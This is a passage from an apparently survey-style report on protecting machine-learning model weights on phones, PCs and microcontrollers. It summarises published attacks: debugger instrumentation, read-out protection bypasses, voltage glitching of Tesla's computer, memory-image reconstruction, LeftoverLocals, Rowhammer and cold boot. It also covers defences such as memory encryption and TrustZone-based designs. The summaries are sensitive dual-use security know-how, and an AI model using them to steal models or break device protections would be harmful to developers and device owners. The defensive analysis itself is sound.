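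He then used debugging tools to follow the running app to the point where it requests a prediction from Core ML. From there he could call the model with his own inputs and receive its outputs. Core ML decrypted the model as usual because the calls came from inside the app that was authorized to use it.

Pastuszak demonstrated this on one app and did not report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory. The test is good evidence that Apple's key handling resists a skilled tester for a while, but weaker evidence about a well-funded attacker or the security of the loaded model.

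The weights stayed secret in this test, but the developer lost control over who uses the model. An attacker could run a paid feature for free or query the model without limit, as with the Android apps that Ren and colleagues operated from outside.

Someone who can only use the model is still worse off than someone who has the weights. They cannot retrain it or move it to a server, and they need a working copy of the app and a suitable phone to keep using it. They may lose access if the developer withdraws the app or changes how it checks licences. They also cannot inspect the weights (white-box access), which would make it easier to design inputs that mislead the model.

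Copying and unauthorised use call for different defences. Protecting the key and the decrypted weights makes a model harder to copy. Stronger encryption does not prevent unauthorised use, so the developer has to control which programs can call the model, check the user's account or limit the number of queries.

### Samsung's attempt to control both

Samsung introduced a system in 2021 that combined encryption with a list of permitted apps. It was part of Knox, the company's security platform for its phones. Samsung Knox's *Securing ML models* describes the keys, and Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* explains what happened on the phone:

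1. **Packaging.** The developer gave Samsung's encryption tool a model and a policy that identified each permitted app by its name, its developer's key and its minimum version. The tool generated a random root key for the model. From this it derived two more keys with HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a key with other data to produce a 256-bit value. One derived key encrypted the model. The other produced an authentication code for the policy, so that nobody could change the list of apps unnoticed. The tool then encrypted the root key with the public half of a key pair that Samsung calls the model origin key.
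2. **Key delivery.** Samsung held the private half of the origin key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. A phone received this private key once, after sending an attestation that its software was genuine. The key went to a trusted applet, a small program inside TrustZone, which could use it only if the phone had started with trusted firmware.
3. **Loading.** The app passed the encrypted package to a Knox system service, which compared the app with the policy. The trusted applet verified the authentication code, recovered the root key and derived the model's decryption key. It gave this key to the Knox service, which decrypted the model and sent it to the accelerator.
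4. **Running.** The app sent inputs to the service and received outputs. It never handled the key or the weights.
5. **Closing.** The service cleared its own memory and told other components to do the same, although model data could remain for a while in a graphics processor's unallocated memory.

The two derived keys used the same root key and the same random value, called a salt, but different fixed strings:

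decryption key = HMAC-SHA256(root key; salt, string A)

validation key = HMAC-SHA256(root key; salt, string B)

Because the function is one-way, someone who learned one of these keys could not use it to calculate the root key or the other key. Samsung considered the finished package safe to publish, and a developer could put it on an open web server.

This design protected the model better than an app that does its own decryption. Instrumenting the app would not reveal the weights, because the app never received them. Starting the phone with altered firmware would make the keys unavailable, which would stop many owners from getting them by replacing the operating system.

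However, the decryption key left TrustZone in the third step. The Knox service that received it was separate from the trusted applet and appears to have run in the ordinary part of the system, where malware with kernel privileges might have been able to read the key. Samsung Knox claims only that the weights are safe from third-party apps. The origin key was another risk. Its public half came with the encryption tool, so all the phones that could open a package needed the same private half, and one extracted copy could have exposed many models.

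Samsung warns in its documentation that the policy does not restrict how a permitted app queries the model, so protection against misuse depends on the integrity of that app. A tester who made calls from inside the app, as Pastuszak did on the iPhone, would look like a legitimate user. The Knox checks would help only if they detected the changes to the phone or app that such a test requires.

Samsung discontinued Knox ML Model Protection with Android 15, according to Samsung Knox's notice *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*. Samsung withdrew the encryption tool and the programming interface and told developers to stop using them. The notice doesn't give a reason or suggest a replacement.

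### When the developer has to do the decryption

Some tools for running models leave encryption largely to the developer. *Encrypt a model*, a guide for the Unity game engine, provides sample code for encrypting and decrypting a model with AES, but the developer has to supply the key and decide how to protect it. If no server or keystore is already in place, the easiest option is to write the key into the app, but this is also the weakest option.

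Even when a developer handles the key better, the decrypted model can be slow to run. In *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a developer on Apple's forum describes an app that downloads an encrypted model, receives its key from a server, stores the key in the system's keychain, and decrypts the model in memory. Core ML loaded the decrypted model and gave correct predictions, but every prediction was drastically slower than with a normally compiled model.

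The developer found that the app ran fast if it wrote the decrypted model to a temporary folder, compiled it there, loaded the result and deleted the files. But this puts readable weights in storage, which the developer wanted to avoid. The owner of the device could copy the files before the app deletes them, or stop it from deleting them. A crash before the deletion could also leave them behind. On a desktop computer, another program might be able to read the folder.

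Home-made encryption can still hinder automated tools. *THEMIS* used run-time extraction on several real apps and sometimes recovered invalid models, because the apps used decryption functions that the method did not recognise. It then traced the functions each app calls while running its model to identify the relevant ones. Unusual code therefore protects a model from someone who is collecting thousands of them, but much less from someone who wants that particular model and has time to study the app.

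### Read-out protection on microcontrollers

Many cheap microcontrollers cannot decrypt the contents of their flash memory while running from it, so their manufacturers provide read-out protection instead. The product's maker sets a protection level in the chip's permanent configuration before selling the device. When the chip starts, it reads this setting and blocks debuggers from reading the flash. The weights remain unencrypted, so an attacker who bypasses the protection can read them without a key.

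*One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) reports a simple way around read protection on the GD32VF103, one of several chips sold as alternatives to the popular STM32 family. With protection on, a debugger could not read the flash directly, but it could still control the processor and load a program into the chip's working memory, and programs there could read the flash. The researchers loaded a small program that sent the flash contents to a computer. Copying everything took less than a minute.

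The chip blocked one route to the data but trusted a processor that the attacker could control. A related chip in the same study, the CKS32F103, allowed only code already in flash to read the flash. The researchers made the processor reuse an instruction already there and extracted the contents within ten minutes. *Taking a Look into Execute-Only Memory* (2019) also mentions three published attacks on the protection of one series of the original STM32 chips, the STM32F0.

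Newer chips can be much harder to attack. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) examines Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, which stores its security settings in a form that resists deliberate faults. The chip enforces these settings using a copy in a register, a tiny piece of working memory, and the copy was easier to disturb. Plin located the register with a microscope that detects faint light from active circuits, then changed it with a laser and regained debug access to protected data.

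An attack like this needs an expensive laboratory and physical access to the chip, whereas the attack on the GD32VF103 needed little more than a debug connection. A complete copy of the flash would include any machine-learning model weights stored in it, although neither attack was aimed at stealing a model.

### Keys that got out

Companies that control both hardware and software have also failed to keep encrypted files secret. In 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of the files that filter inputs and outputs for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features.

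The attacks on Tesla's Autopilot, the computer that runs its cars' driver-assistance software, are documented in more detail. Researchers presented the first of them in 2023 at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. They briefly disturbed the computer's supply voltage during start-up, which gave them root access and let them extract code, user data and several keys. One of these keys is unique to that computer and identifies it to Tesla's servers. The conference abstract does not say that this key decrypts the driving models.

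The weights have a separate key. *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how the fourth generation of the computer handles it. Tesla's server encrypts the weight key for the particular car and signs the message. A safety processor in the car decrypts the key. The computer then encrypts it again with a key tied to its own chip and saves it in flash. To run the model, the computer recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside the neural processor's protected memory. According to the slides, the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

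Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked the start-up check that all of this relies on. The chip compares the certificate in its replaceable flash with a fixed fingerprint, and accepts software only if they match. By very briefly lowering the voltage at the right moment, the researchers made the chip accept their own certificate, and with it their software. The attack worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. At about 33 attempts a second, a success took around six seconds on average, although they measured this on only one chip.

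Once the researchers had their own software running, they could extract the weight key because it passed through the safety processor's memory in readable form. The chip's root keys appear to have stayed secret. The chip can load such keys into key slots, where its encryption hardware can use them but software cannot read them, and the researchers recommend doing this whenever possible. Keeping the weight key in a slot too would have made the weights harder to copy, but an attacker who controlled the computer might still have been able to make it run the model.

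## Can the weights be read from working memory?

An encrypted model has to be decrypted before it runs because each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, and an ordinary processor can only multiply numbers it can read. Researchers have found ways to calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for large models.

A chip could decrypt one small block of weights at a time internally, use it and discard it, so that no readable weights reached DRAM. Most phones and PCs instead keep the whole decrypted model in DRAM because they use the weights so often. A language model reads nearly all its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. At ten tokens a second, a 4 GB model reads about 40 GB of weights every second, and decrypting them each time in software would leave the processor little time for anything else.

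Malware with kernel privileges can read the copy of the weights in working memory directly, and so can an owner who has taken over the operating system. Another app would need to exploit a flaw in the hardware or its drivers to read it. Someone with physical access to the device can bypass the software and access the memory chips or the wiring.

### Rebuilding a model from a memory image

A program with kernel privileges can save the entire contents of working memory to a file, called a memory image. The image contains the model's weights, but they are just long runs of unlabelled numbers. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds these numbers and reassembles the model. The tool is for accident and crime investigators, who can't rely on the vendor's original file if a car or phone has retrained its model since delivery.

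The tested programs ran their models in Python, which tracks its objects so that it can delete unused ones. The tool searches these objects for one organised like a neural network, then reads the names and shapes of its layers. In PyTorch, one of the two frameworks tested, it can follow links from each layer to the weights. TensorFlow's links are incomplete, so the tool searches memory for blocks with the right name, shape and size. It has to reject blocks that the program no longer uses, and in one TensorFlow test it discarded 849 invalid candidates.

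Graphics memory is harder to interpret because it doesn't mark where one layer's weights end and the next layer's begin. The layers' starting addresses are in main memory, so the tool needs an image of both memories.

Oygenblik and colleagues recovered every weight of all 30 models they tested, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights. The rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. However, the 30 models were five network designs, each run in three versions of each of two frameworks, so the test covered less variety than 30 separate designs would have.

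The tool also worked on models that were still learning. For each of two such models, Oygenblik and colleagues took ten memory images five minutes apart and recovered the model's current version every time.

All the tests ran on a Linux PC with an Nvidia graphics card and unobfuscated software. Phone apps generally use other frameworks, which store their models differently. Oygenblik and colleagues expect that an investigator could add support for another framework by describing a few more types of internal object, since PyTorch and TensorFlow each needed fewer than ten. Their method also requires a complete memory image, which a TEE is designed to stop anyone from capturing.

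Recovered weights may not be enough to run an unusual model. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) points out that earlier recovery methods ignore the program code that a model needs for reuse. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues) takes another approach, watching compiled models as they run on edge devices. It reverse-engineered a model built with a closed-source compiler well enough to design deceptive inputs with partial knowledge of the model.

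Unlike the run-time instrumentation described earlier, taking a memory image doesn't require a thief who owns the device to add code to the app, so the app's checks for debuggers are less likely to interfere.

### Data that the last program left behind

Operating systems normally wipe main memory before giving it to another program, but some GPUs have not done the same with their local memory, a small, fast store next to the processing cores. A GPU works through a series of short routines. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on affected GPUs, each routine could read whatever the previous one had left in local memory, even if the data belonged to a different app. The attacker only needed to be able to run ordinary GPU programs, which usually requires no special permission.

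The amount leaked depends on the size of the local memory. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total. The language model in the demonstration had 7 billion weights in roughly 33 layers, so an attacker who read the local memory after each layer would collect:

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB per query

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a longer account from the security company where Sorensen and Khlaaf worked, gives a matching figure. Only about 80 MB of the data is weights, and most of the rest is intermediate results. Seven billion weights take about 4.4 GB even at 5 bits each, so the attacker gets less than 2% of the model. Listening to more queries would probably add little, because the GPU tends to process the weights in the same order and leave the same pieces behind.

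The model's answers leaked much more completely. The last layer multiplies a list of numbers, about 4 KB in size, by a table of weights of about 128 MB. The list fits in local memory, so an attacker can steal all of it. The table doesn't fit, but the 80 MB of leaked weights is enough to identify a publicly available model, which the attacker can download to get the table. Repeating the multiplication then reveals the answer, apart from a few missing, repeated or wrong words.

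This method of reading answers therefore works only if the attacker can get the weights elsewhere. It is a serious privacy problem for users of open models, but it doesn't give a competitor a copy of a secret model. For the demonstration to work, Trail of Bits also had to replace one of the language model program's calculation routines with a more conventional one that kept the whole 4 KB in local memory.

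Trail of Bits tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from three vendors. The table shows the situation in January 2024, when the company published its findings, and AMD's later fix.

| GPU vendor | Exposure | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Several devices, including the M2 MacBook Air | Fixed in A17 and M3 processors; at least one older iPad also appeared to be patched |
| AMD | Affected | Optional driver mode, available from May 2024 for the first products |
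| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Google found the leak on some GPUs | Driver release in December 2023 |
| Nvidia and Arm | Vendors said their GPUs were not affected | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in testing | None needed |

Phones were harder to attack than desktop computers. Trail of Bits could not run a GPU program in the background while another app used the GPU in the foreground. The attack worked only if both apps were on screen side by side, or if the user quickly switched from the victim's app to the attacker's. Web pages could not read the leftover data, because browsers add their own memory checks.

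Other parts of a GPU can also hold leftover data. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a similar leak of image data from registers, the tiny stores that hold the numbers a processor is currently using. Samsung Knox warned of leftover model data in a GPU's unallocated memory. This is more worrying for model owners than the local-memory leak because a GPU's main memory can hold a complete model, but Samsung did not say that another app could read the data.

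Moving the calculations to a GPU doesn't necessarily clear main memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers put sixteen recognisable strings into prompts for a language model running with GPU acceleration. They recovered nine of the strings from main memory right after one request, and all sixteen after two more. After the model's server process ended, they found none in the regions they examined, but they could not tell whether the operating system had overwritten the physical memory. They searched for prompts and did not measure how long copies of the weights survive.

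### Using Rowhammer to read memory

Rowhammer is best known as a way to change memory, but it can also reveal what is stored there. The bits directly above and below a weak memory cell help determine whether it flips. For example, a cell that holds 0 is most likely to flip if both neighbours hold 1.

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy et al., 2021) used this effect to steal weights. The attacker controls the weak cell and one of its neighbours, and gets the operating system to place some of the victim's weights on the weak cell's other side. The attacker then sets the weak cell to 0 and the neighbour to 1, and hammers the rows. The victim's bit is probably 1 if the weak cell flips and probably 0 if it doesn't. The attacker reads only their own memory, so the usual separation between programs doesn't prevent the attack.

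Each round reveals only the few bits that lie next to weak cells, so the attacker has to make the operating system move the victim's weights repeatedly until different bits land next to those cells. The attacker recovers only some of the model's bits, scattered across the model.

Of these bits, the first ones in each weight are much more useful to the attacker than the last. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, for example from −128 to 127. The first bit gives the sign and halves the range, and each bit after it halves the range again, so a weight that starts with 01 must lie between 64 and 127. The last bit alone only shows whether the weight is odd or even, so Rakin and colleagues ignore a bit unless they also know all the bits before it.

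An attacker who recovers most of a model's bits may still know fewer than half of its weights exactly. If the attacker has 90% of the bits, scattered at random, only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of the 8-bit weights are known exactly. Another 10% lack their leading bit, so the method treats them as unknown, and the remaining 47% are known to lie within a range. For one network in the study, the missing 10% of bits would amount to 105.6 million bits.

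Training fills these gaps. Rakin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and has up to 10% of the original training data, with labels. The attacker builds a substitute network, fixes the weights that are known exactly, and trains the others to minimise:

error on the labelled examples + λ × distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges

The middle of a weight's range is (*W*min + *W*max)/2, which is 95.5 for the weight that starts with 01. λ sets how strongly training pulls each partly known weight towards the middle of its range. If a weight leaves its range, the procedure moves it back to the nearest limit. Weights without usable bits can take any value that reduces the error. In the final rounds, the procedure drops the penalty and the limits so that training can make small adjustments to all but the fixed weights.

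The best substitutes were more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Deceptive pictures designed with a substitute reduced the original model's accuracy to about 1–2%, close to what an attacker could achieve with the real weights. Attacks were similarly effective when the attacker knew only the leading bit of each weight.

The result is still an imitation of the model, not an exact copy, and the attacker needs suitable training data to make it. The method also assumes a computer that runs the attacker's program alongside the model and moves memory to disk when space runs short. Such a computer is more like a shared server or a desktop PC than a phone. To apply the method to a language model with billions of weights, the attacker would have to recover many more bits and might find it harder to get examples from that model's training data.

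A newer attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of missing bits. It used Rowhammer on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, to flip a bit in the page tables, which record the parts of physical memory each program may use. The flipped bit gave the attackers' program, which started with no special privileges, control of its own page table entries. The program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory.

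Such a program could in principle copy a complete model. Lin and colleagues extracted language model weights and used them to identify the model's family, but they did not build a working copy. Their attack also depended on the card. They saw no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or a server card, though Nvidia has said that several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable to Rowhammer. They ran the tests with error correction off, which was the default on some rented cloud machines with the card they attacked.

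### Chilled memory and tapped connections

DRAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off because the charge in each cell leaks away gradually, over seconds at room temperature and much more slowly in the cold. Halderman and colleagues cooled memory to about −50 °C with an upside-down can of compressed air and found that fewer than 1% of bits had decayed after ten minutes without power (*Lest We Remember*, 2008). In a cold boot attack, someone chills the memory, cuts the power and restarts the device with a small program that saves whatever remains. If the memory is on a removable module, the attacker can also move it to another computer.

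Won, Chatterjee and colleagues applied this to machine learning in *DeepFreeze* (2021). They attacked Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial USB accelerator that received its models from a Raspberry Pi. They recovered the network's complete structure and its weights with an error rate of 0.04%, and the copy lost at most 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. Intel's software could encrypt model files, but this did not hinder the attack.

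Less careful chilling can damage a copy. Many models store weights as floating-point numbers, in which a few bits set the scale. An error in one of those bits can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one. Accuracy fell by as much as 70% at the higher error rates of other cold boot attacks. Won and colleagues repaired such copies without the original training data by using knowledge distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

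Phones are harder to attack because manufacturers solder the memory in place, often directly on top of the processor. An attacker would have to restart the phone with their own software, which a locked start-up process should prevent. Small computers and industrial devices that start from a removable card may have no such lock.

Physical access also lets an attacker record data as it travels between chips. In a desktop computer, the weights reach a separate graphics card over a connection called PCIe, and consumer systems normally send them unencrypted. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how to reconstruct a model from this traffic. The main difficulty was interpreting millions of packets, some out of order, in formats that Nvidia doesn't document. The researchers first studied the traffic from known models, then used what they learned to pick out the weights and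 identify the calculation in each layer.

The attack reconstructed all three networks tested, on three Nvidia GeForce cards, by recording the processing of a single image. The copies matched the originals' accuracy on 10,000 test pictures. Rakin and colleagues describe this as an open channel rather than a side channel because the attacker reads unencrypted data, and they note that encrypting the connection would stop it. The attack doesn't transfer easily to phones, where the main processor and accelerator usually share a chip.

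Power and electromagnetic attacks try to infer weights from a chip's physical emissions, without reading any stored or transmitted copy. *Kraken* (2026), for example, reports statistical traces of a language model's weights in the radio signals from a GPU.

### Working memory that keeps its contents

Some experimental chips would make chilling unnecessary. In resistive in-memory computing, a grid of cells both stores the weights and does the arithmetic. Each cell's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, represents one weight. If the chip applies voltages *V*ⱼ to the grid's inputs, the current at output *i* is:

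*I*ᵢ = Σⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ

where *G*ᵢⱼ is the conductance of the cell that connects the two. This sum is exactly what a layer of a neural network has to calculate. The chip saves energy because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, but the cells also keep their conductance without power. Someone who steals the chip can take as long as they like to read it. Microcontrollers that run a model directly from flash memory already have much the same weakness.

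Ordinary encryption doesn't suit these chips. The grid calculates directly with the values in its cells, so encrypted weights give useless answers. To decrypt a model, the chip would have to rewrite the cells, which takes time and energy and gradually wears them out. Rewriting every cell before and after each use would cancel much of the benefit of the design.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed a more efficient method in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*. It changes only the weights that most affect the model's errors, and the chip restores them when it needs them. In ResNet-101, a large image classifier, changing about 20 weights per layer was enough to make the model useless, so the chip has to rewrite only a tiny fraction of its cells.

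This protects the model's accuracy better than its weights, nearly all of which stay readable. An attacker with some suitable training data might repair the few altered weights, much as DeepSteal fills in missing bits. A sudden power cut could also leave the correct values in the cells, so the chip has to disguise them again soon after use.

### What clearing, isolation and encryption cost

Clearing local memory would stop the LeftoverLocals attack, but only if the GPU does it before any other program can run. Trail of Bits found that one set of AMD drivers already cleared the memory with a separate routine. An attacker's routine could run between the calculation and the clearing, so the GPU has to run the two as a single step. App developers can instead clear the memory in their own GPU routines, although many rely on libraries they would find hard to change.

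AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a fix that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between them. An administrator has to switch this mode on. AMD expects it to slow down computers where several programs would otherwise share the GPU, but gives no figures. The Windows driver that includes the fix for the card used in the demonstration is dated June 2025, almost 17 months after the leak became public. Trail of Bits' tests suggest that Nvidia and Intel already clear this memory, so the slowdown may be tolerable.

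Clearing memory cannot protect a model while it is in use. Defending against Rowhammer attacks requires stronger isolation or more reliable memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's driver could keep page tables away from the memory that programs control, which would block their method. Switching on error correction also stops their attack, but on this type of card it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%. They expect a stronger attack could get past error correction by flipping three or more bits at once, as researchers have already done with ordinary DRAM.

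*CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising how a model is arranged in GPU memory, so that someone who copies the memory can't easily reassemble the weights. The design is for companies that run models on servers, and it assumes that the host computer is secure. On a phone or home PC, the likely thief owns the host computer and could look there for the correct arrangement.

Memory encryption is the most direct answer to chilled memory and tapped wiring. Circuits inside the processor or accelerator encrypt data on its way to DRAM and decrypt it on its way back, so the memory chips and the wires between them carry only scrambled data. A common method combines each block of data with a stream of random-looking bits:

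stored block = data XOR AES(key; address, version number)

XOR flips a data bit when the corresponding bit of the stream is 1. The version number has to change every time the processor writes to the same address, because reusing a stream would reveal how the old and new data differ. A general-purpose processor has to track a huge number of version numbers. Fetching them from memory adds traffic, and checking that nobody has altered the data adds more.

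Memory protection is easier for neural networks because their weights don't change during inference, so one version number can cover a whole model. The timing of writes for intermediate results is also predictable. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) uses this regularity to compute version numbers on the chip instead of storing them in DRAM. *GuardNN* (2022), a related design from the same group, also tailors memory protection to the way neural networks use memory. *SEAL* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2021) stores version numbers next to the data and leaves some of the weights unencrypted, on the argument that they are of little use without the others.

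| Design | Test | Slowdown compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Simulation | 5–7% fewer instructions per clock cycle |
| GuardNN | Prototype on a reprogrammable chip | About 3% for inference |
| MGX | Simulation | About 4% on average, against 28% for conventional protection |

These figures use different baselines, and the designs offer different protection, so the figures don't show which design is best. They suggest that an accelerator designed for neural networks could encrypt its memory with a modest loss of speed. However, a developer can't add the circuits for this to phones that people already own.

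The smallest devices have fewer options. Tsiatsikas and colleagues discuss an earlier survey of machine learning on microcontrollers. It concluded that strong countermeasures such as masking (mixing random numbers into calculations to hide the real values) need too much computing power, and that lighter measures, such as secure start-up and read-out protection, are more practical.

Memory encryption also gives little protection against malicious software. The processor decrypts data for any program that has permission to read it, and malware with kernel privileges can give itself that permission. GuardNN keeps the key inside the accelerator and gives the host computer no instruction that would release the weights in readable form. If the accelerator itself is secure, even the device's owner could not read the weights, but could still use the model.

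## Can a whole model run inside trusted hardware?

A device can run a whole model in a TEE to keep the weights from malware with kernel privileges, or from an owner who has taken over the operating system. Manufacturers built phone TEEs for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint. Researchers have now used these TEEs to run language models with 8 billion weights at close to normal speed, but only on development boards whose system software they had modified.

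### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone divides a phone's processor into two worlds. Android and all ordinary apps run in the normal world, while the secure world runs its own small operating system and a few trusted applications. Both worlds use the same processor cores. The secure world can access everything on the device, but the normal world cannot access secure memory or secure devices (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *FlexServe*, 2026).

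*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hardware enforces this. One controller marks up to eight regions of physical memory as secure and stops the normal world from reading them. Each region must be one unbroken block. A second controller guards the registers that software uses to operate devices such as accelerators. Many devices can read memory without going through the processor, so the first controller also checks their requests.

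An app sends a request to the secure world through a driver in the ordinary operating system. The driver executes a special instruction that hands control to the secure monitor, the most privileged program on the chip. The monitor switches the core to its secure state, and the secure operating system passes the request to the right trusted application. The answer returns by the same route. For a language model, the app would send a prompt and receive text, while the weights stayed in secure memory.

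TrustZone does not encrypt DRAM, and both Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as chilling the memory, from their threat models.

Android uses the TEE for tasks such as checking passcodes, matching fingerprints, storing keys and protecting media from copying (Google, 2026). These tasks need little memory. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure world's typical share of memory at 10 to 32 MB.

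PCs with Intel processors used to have a different TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which lets a program create an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors for PCs, starting with the 11th generation in 2021, but kept it in its Xeon server processors. A defence that needs SGX would therefore work only on older laptops and desktops.

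### Why large models don't fit

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that ordinary TEEs have too little secure memory and computing power to host a full language model. This fairly describes phones as manufacturers ship them. On the board that Wang and colleagues used, the open model Llama-3-8B needs 8.4 GB for its working data and its 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each. That is more than 250 times the 32 MB at the top of the typical range for secure memory.

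A manufacturer could set a phone to reserve more secure memory at start-up, but other apps couldn't use that memory. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB right after start-up. When they permanently reserved 8 GB of a 16 GB board's memory as secure, a database in the normal world completed 43% fewer transactions per second.

Allocating secure memory only when the model runs is slow because the memory must be one unbroken block, and the operating system has to move other programs' data to make room. With 8 GB already in use, allocating another 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds on the board, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation of the same size.

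The accelerator is another obstacle. A phone's neural processor takes its instructions from a driver in the normal world, so a model in the secure world normally has to run on the main processor. Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds for Llama-3-8B to read a 512-token prompt this way. The neural processor on their board was 12.5 times as fast. Moving its driver into the secure world would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code or more to the software that has to be free of serious flaws. Keeping a driver in each world would also be slow, because each handover takes 32 milliseconds and a model sends the neural processor many separate jobs.

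Finally, the device has to load the model from flash into secure memory. The normal world manages the storage, so the stored file must be encrypted. Starting Llama-3-8B from scratch added 11.6 seconds. Clearing memory took up to 4.2 seconds of that, preparing the software 2.3 seconds and decryption 0.9 seconds. Reading the file took most of the rest.

Decryption is the smallest of these overheads. The trusted application in TZ-LLM decrypts the weights on the main processor's cores instead of using the slow hardware keystore.

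### Moving memory and the neural processor between worlds

TZ-LLM hides much of the loading time by doing several things at once. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next. While the processor works on one layer, the system prepares the following ones:

1. The normal operating system clears a block of memory directly after the existing secure region.
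2. It reads the next encrypted weights from flash into this block.
3. The secure world extends its region over the block, which locks the normal world out.
4. The trusted application decrypts the weights and uses them when the calculation reaches that layer.

After the model has answered, the system releases memory from the end of the region, so the remaining memory is still contiguous. The model's first layers stay in memory longest, so the next request can start sooner.

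Wang and colleagues split the work of the neural processor's driver between two drivers. The normal driver still manages power and scheduling, while a secure driver of about 1,000 lines of code starts the model's jobs and detects when they finish. Each job has an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver takes control of the neural processor, waits for any earlier job to end, gives the processor access to secure memory and runs the real job. The secure driver also numbers the jobs, so a compromised operating system cannot repeat or reorder them.

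FlexServe removes the need for unbroken blocks of memory by using a second layer of address translation, which processors provide for virtual machines. An operating system normally decides which physical memory each address refers to, but with the second layer, a small monitor beneath it controls the final mapping. If the monitor removes a page (a small unit of memory) from that mapping, the operating system can no longer reach it. Protected pages can therefore be scattered anywhere in memory, and FlexServe set up 8 GB of them in 0.57 seconds.

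The normal operating system can still request memory back when other apps need it. The secure world then selects which pages to release and wipes them first. FlexServe handles the neural processor in a similar way. While the model is using it, the monitor hides the existing driver and the processor's control registers from the operating system, and restricts the processor to protected pages. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds.

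Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this second layer of translation. In their tests it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, and it doesn't by itself stop other devices from reading protected memory. FlexServe's monitor prevents those reads by also controlling the devices' address maps. To avoid the slowdown, it turns the extra translation off when nobody has used the model for a while. But Wang and colleagues point out that the system must wipe the protected memory first, so it would have to load the model again for the next request.

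### How fast the protected models run

Both groups tested their systems on small development boards rather than phones. Wang and colleagues used an Orange Pi 5 Plus, and Wu and colleagues used a NanoPC-T6. Each board has 16 GB of memory and a modest neural processor. The models had between 1.1 billion and 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each.

Both groups compared their system with a naive protected version that loads the model afresh for each request and calculates only on the main processor. TZ-LLM shortened the delay before the first token of the answer by 76.1% to 90.9% on realistic prompts. FlexServe was 7.15 times as fast as the naive version on average when it had no weights left in memory from earlier requests. (Its headline figure of 10.05 matches the average of this test and two others in which it could keep some.)

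The comparison with an unprotected model matters more than the one with the naive version, which is easy to beat. Once the answer had begun, TZ-LLM produced tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than an unprotected model, and FlexServe 0.57% to 6.29% more slowly, differences that few users would notice.

The delay before the first token is more of a problem. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than an unprotected model that also had to load from flash. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead was up to 8.5 times. It was only 13.0% to 18.9% for 512-token prompts, because longer prompts give the system more time to load weights in the background. A phone whose owner often asks short questions would need to keep part of the model in secure memory.

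Wu and colleagues also built an improved baseline, similar to TZ-LLM, that had overlapped loading and access to the neural processor but still used unbroken memory blocks. Without stored weights, FlexServe was on average 1.85 times as fast as this baseline. The two were about equally fast when no other program was using much memory, but FlexServe was up to 3.05 times as fast as memory filled up. Phones usually fill their memory with recently used apps, so nearly full memory is probably the more realistic condition.

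Models that use only some of their weights for each request are harder to run inside trusted hardware. TZ-LLM loads all the weights of such a model, including those the request doesn't use. For a design like Apple's 20-billion-weight model, which saves memory by bringing only selected blocks into DRAM, this would cancel most of the saving.

### Protected virtual machines

Google has taken a different approach. The Android Open Source Project's *Why AVF?* argues against putting more software into TrustZone, because a flaw in any part of the secure world is likely to compromise the whole device. It also objects that TrustZone relies on the manufacturer to allocate resources in advance.

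Android 13 therefore introduced the Android Virtualization Framework, which can run protected virtual machines. Each is a small operating system with its own memory, separate from the phone's main Android system. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Android and controls access to memory, prevents Android from accessing the memory of these machines. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, this protection holds even if an attacker has compromised Android. Google's hypervisor is pKVM, but the chip maker Qualcomm replaced it with its own, Gunyah, according to Heragu's article for Qualcomm's developers.

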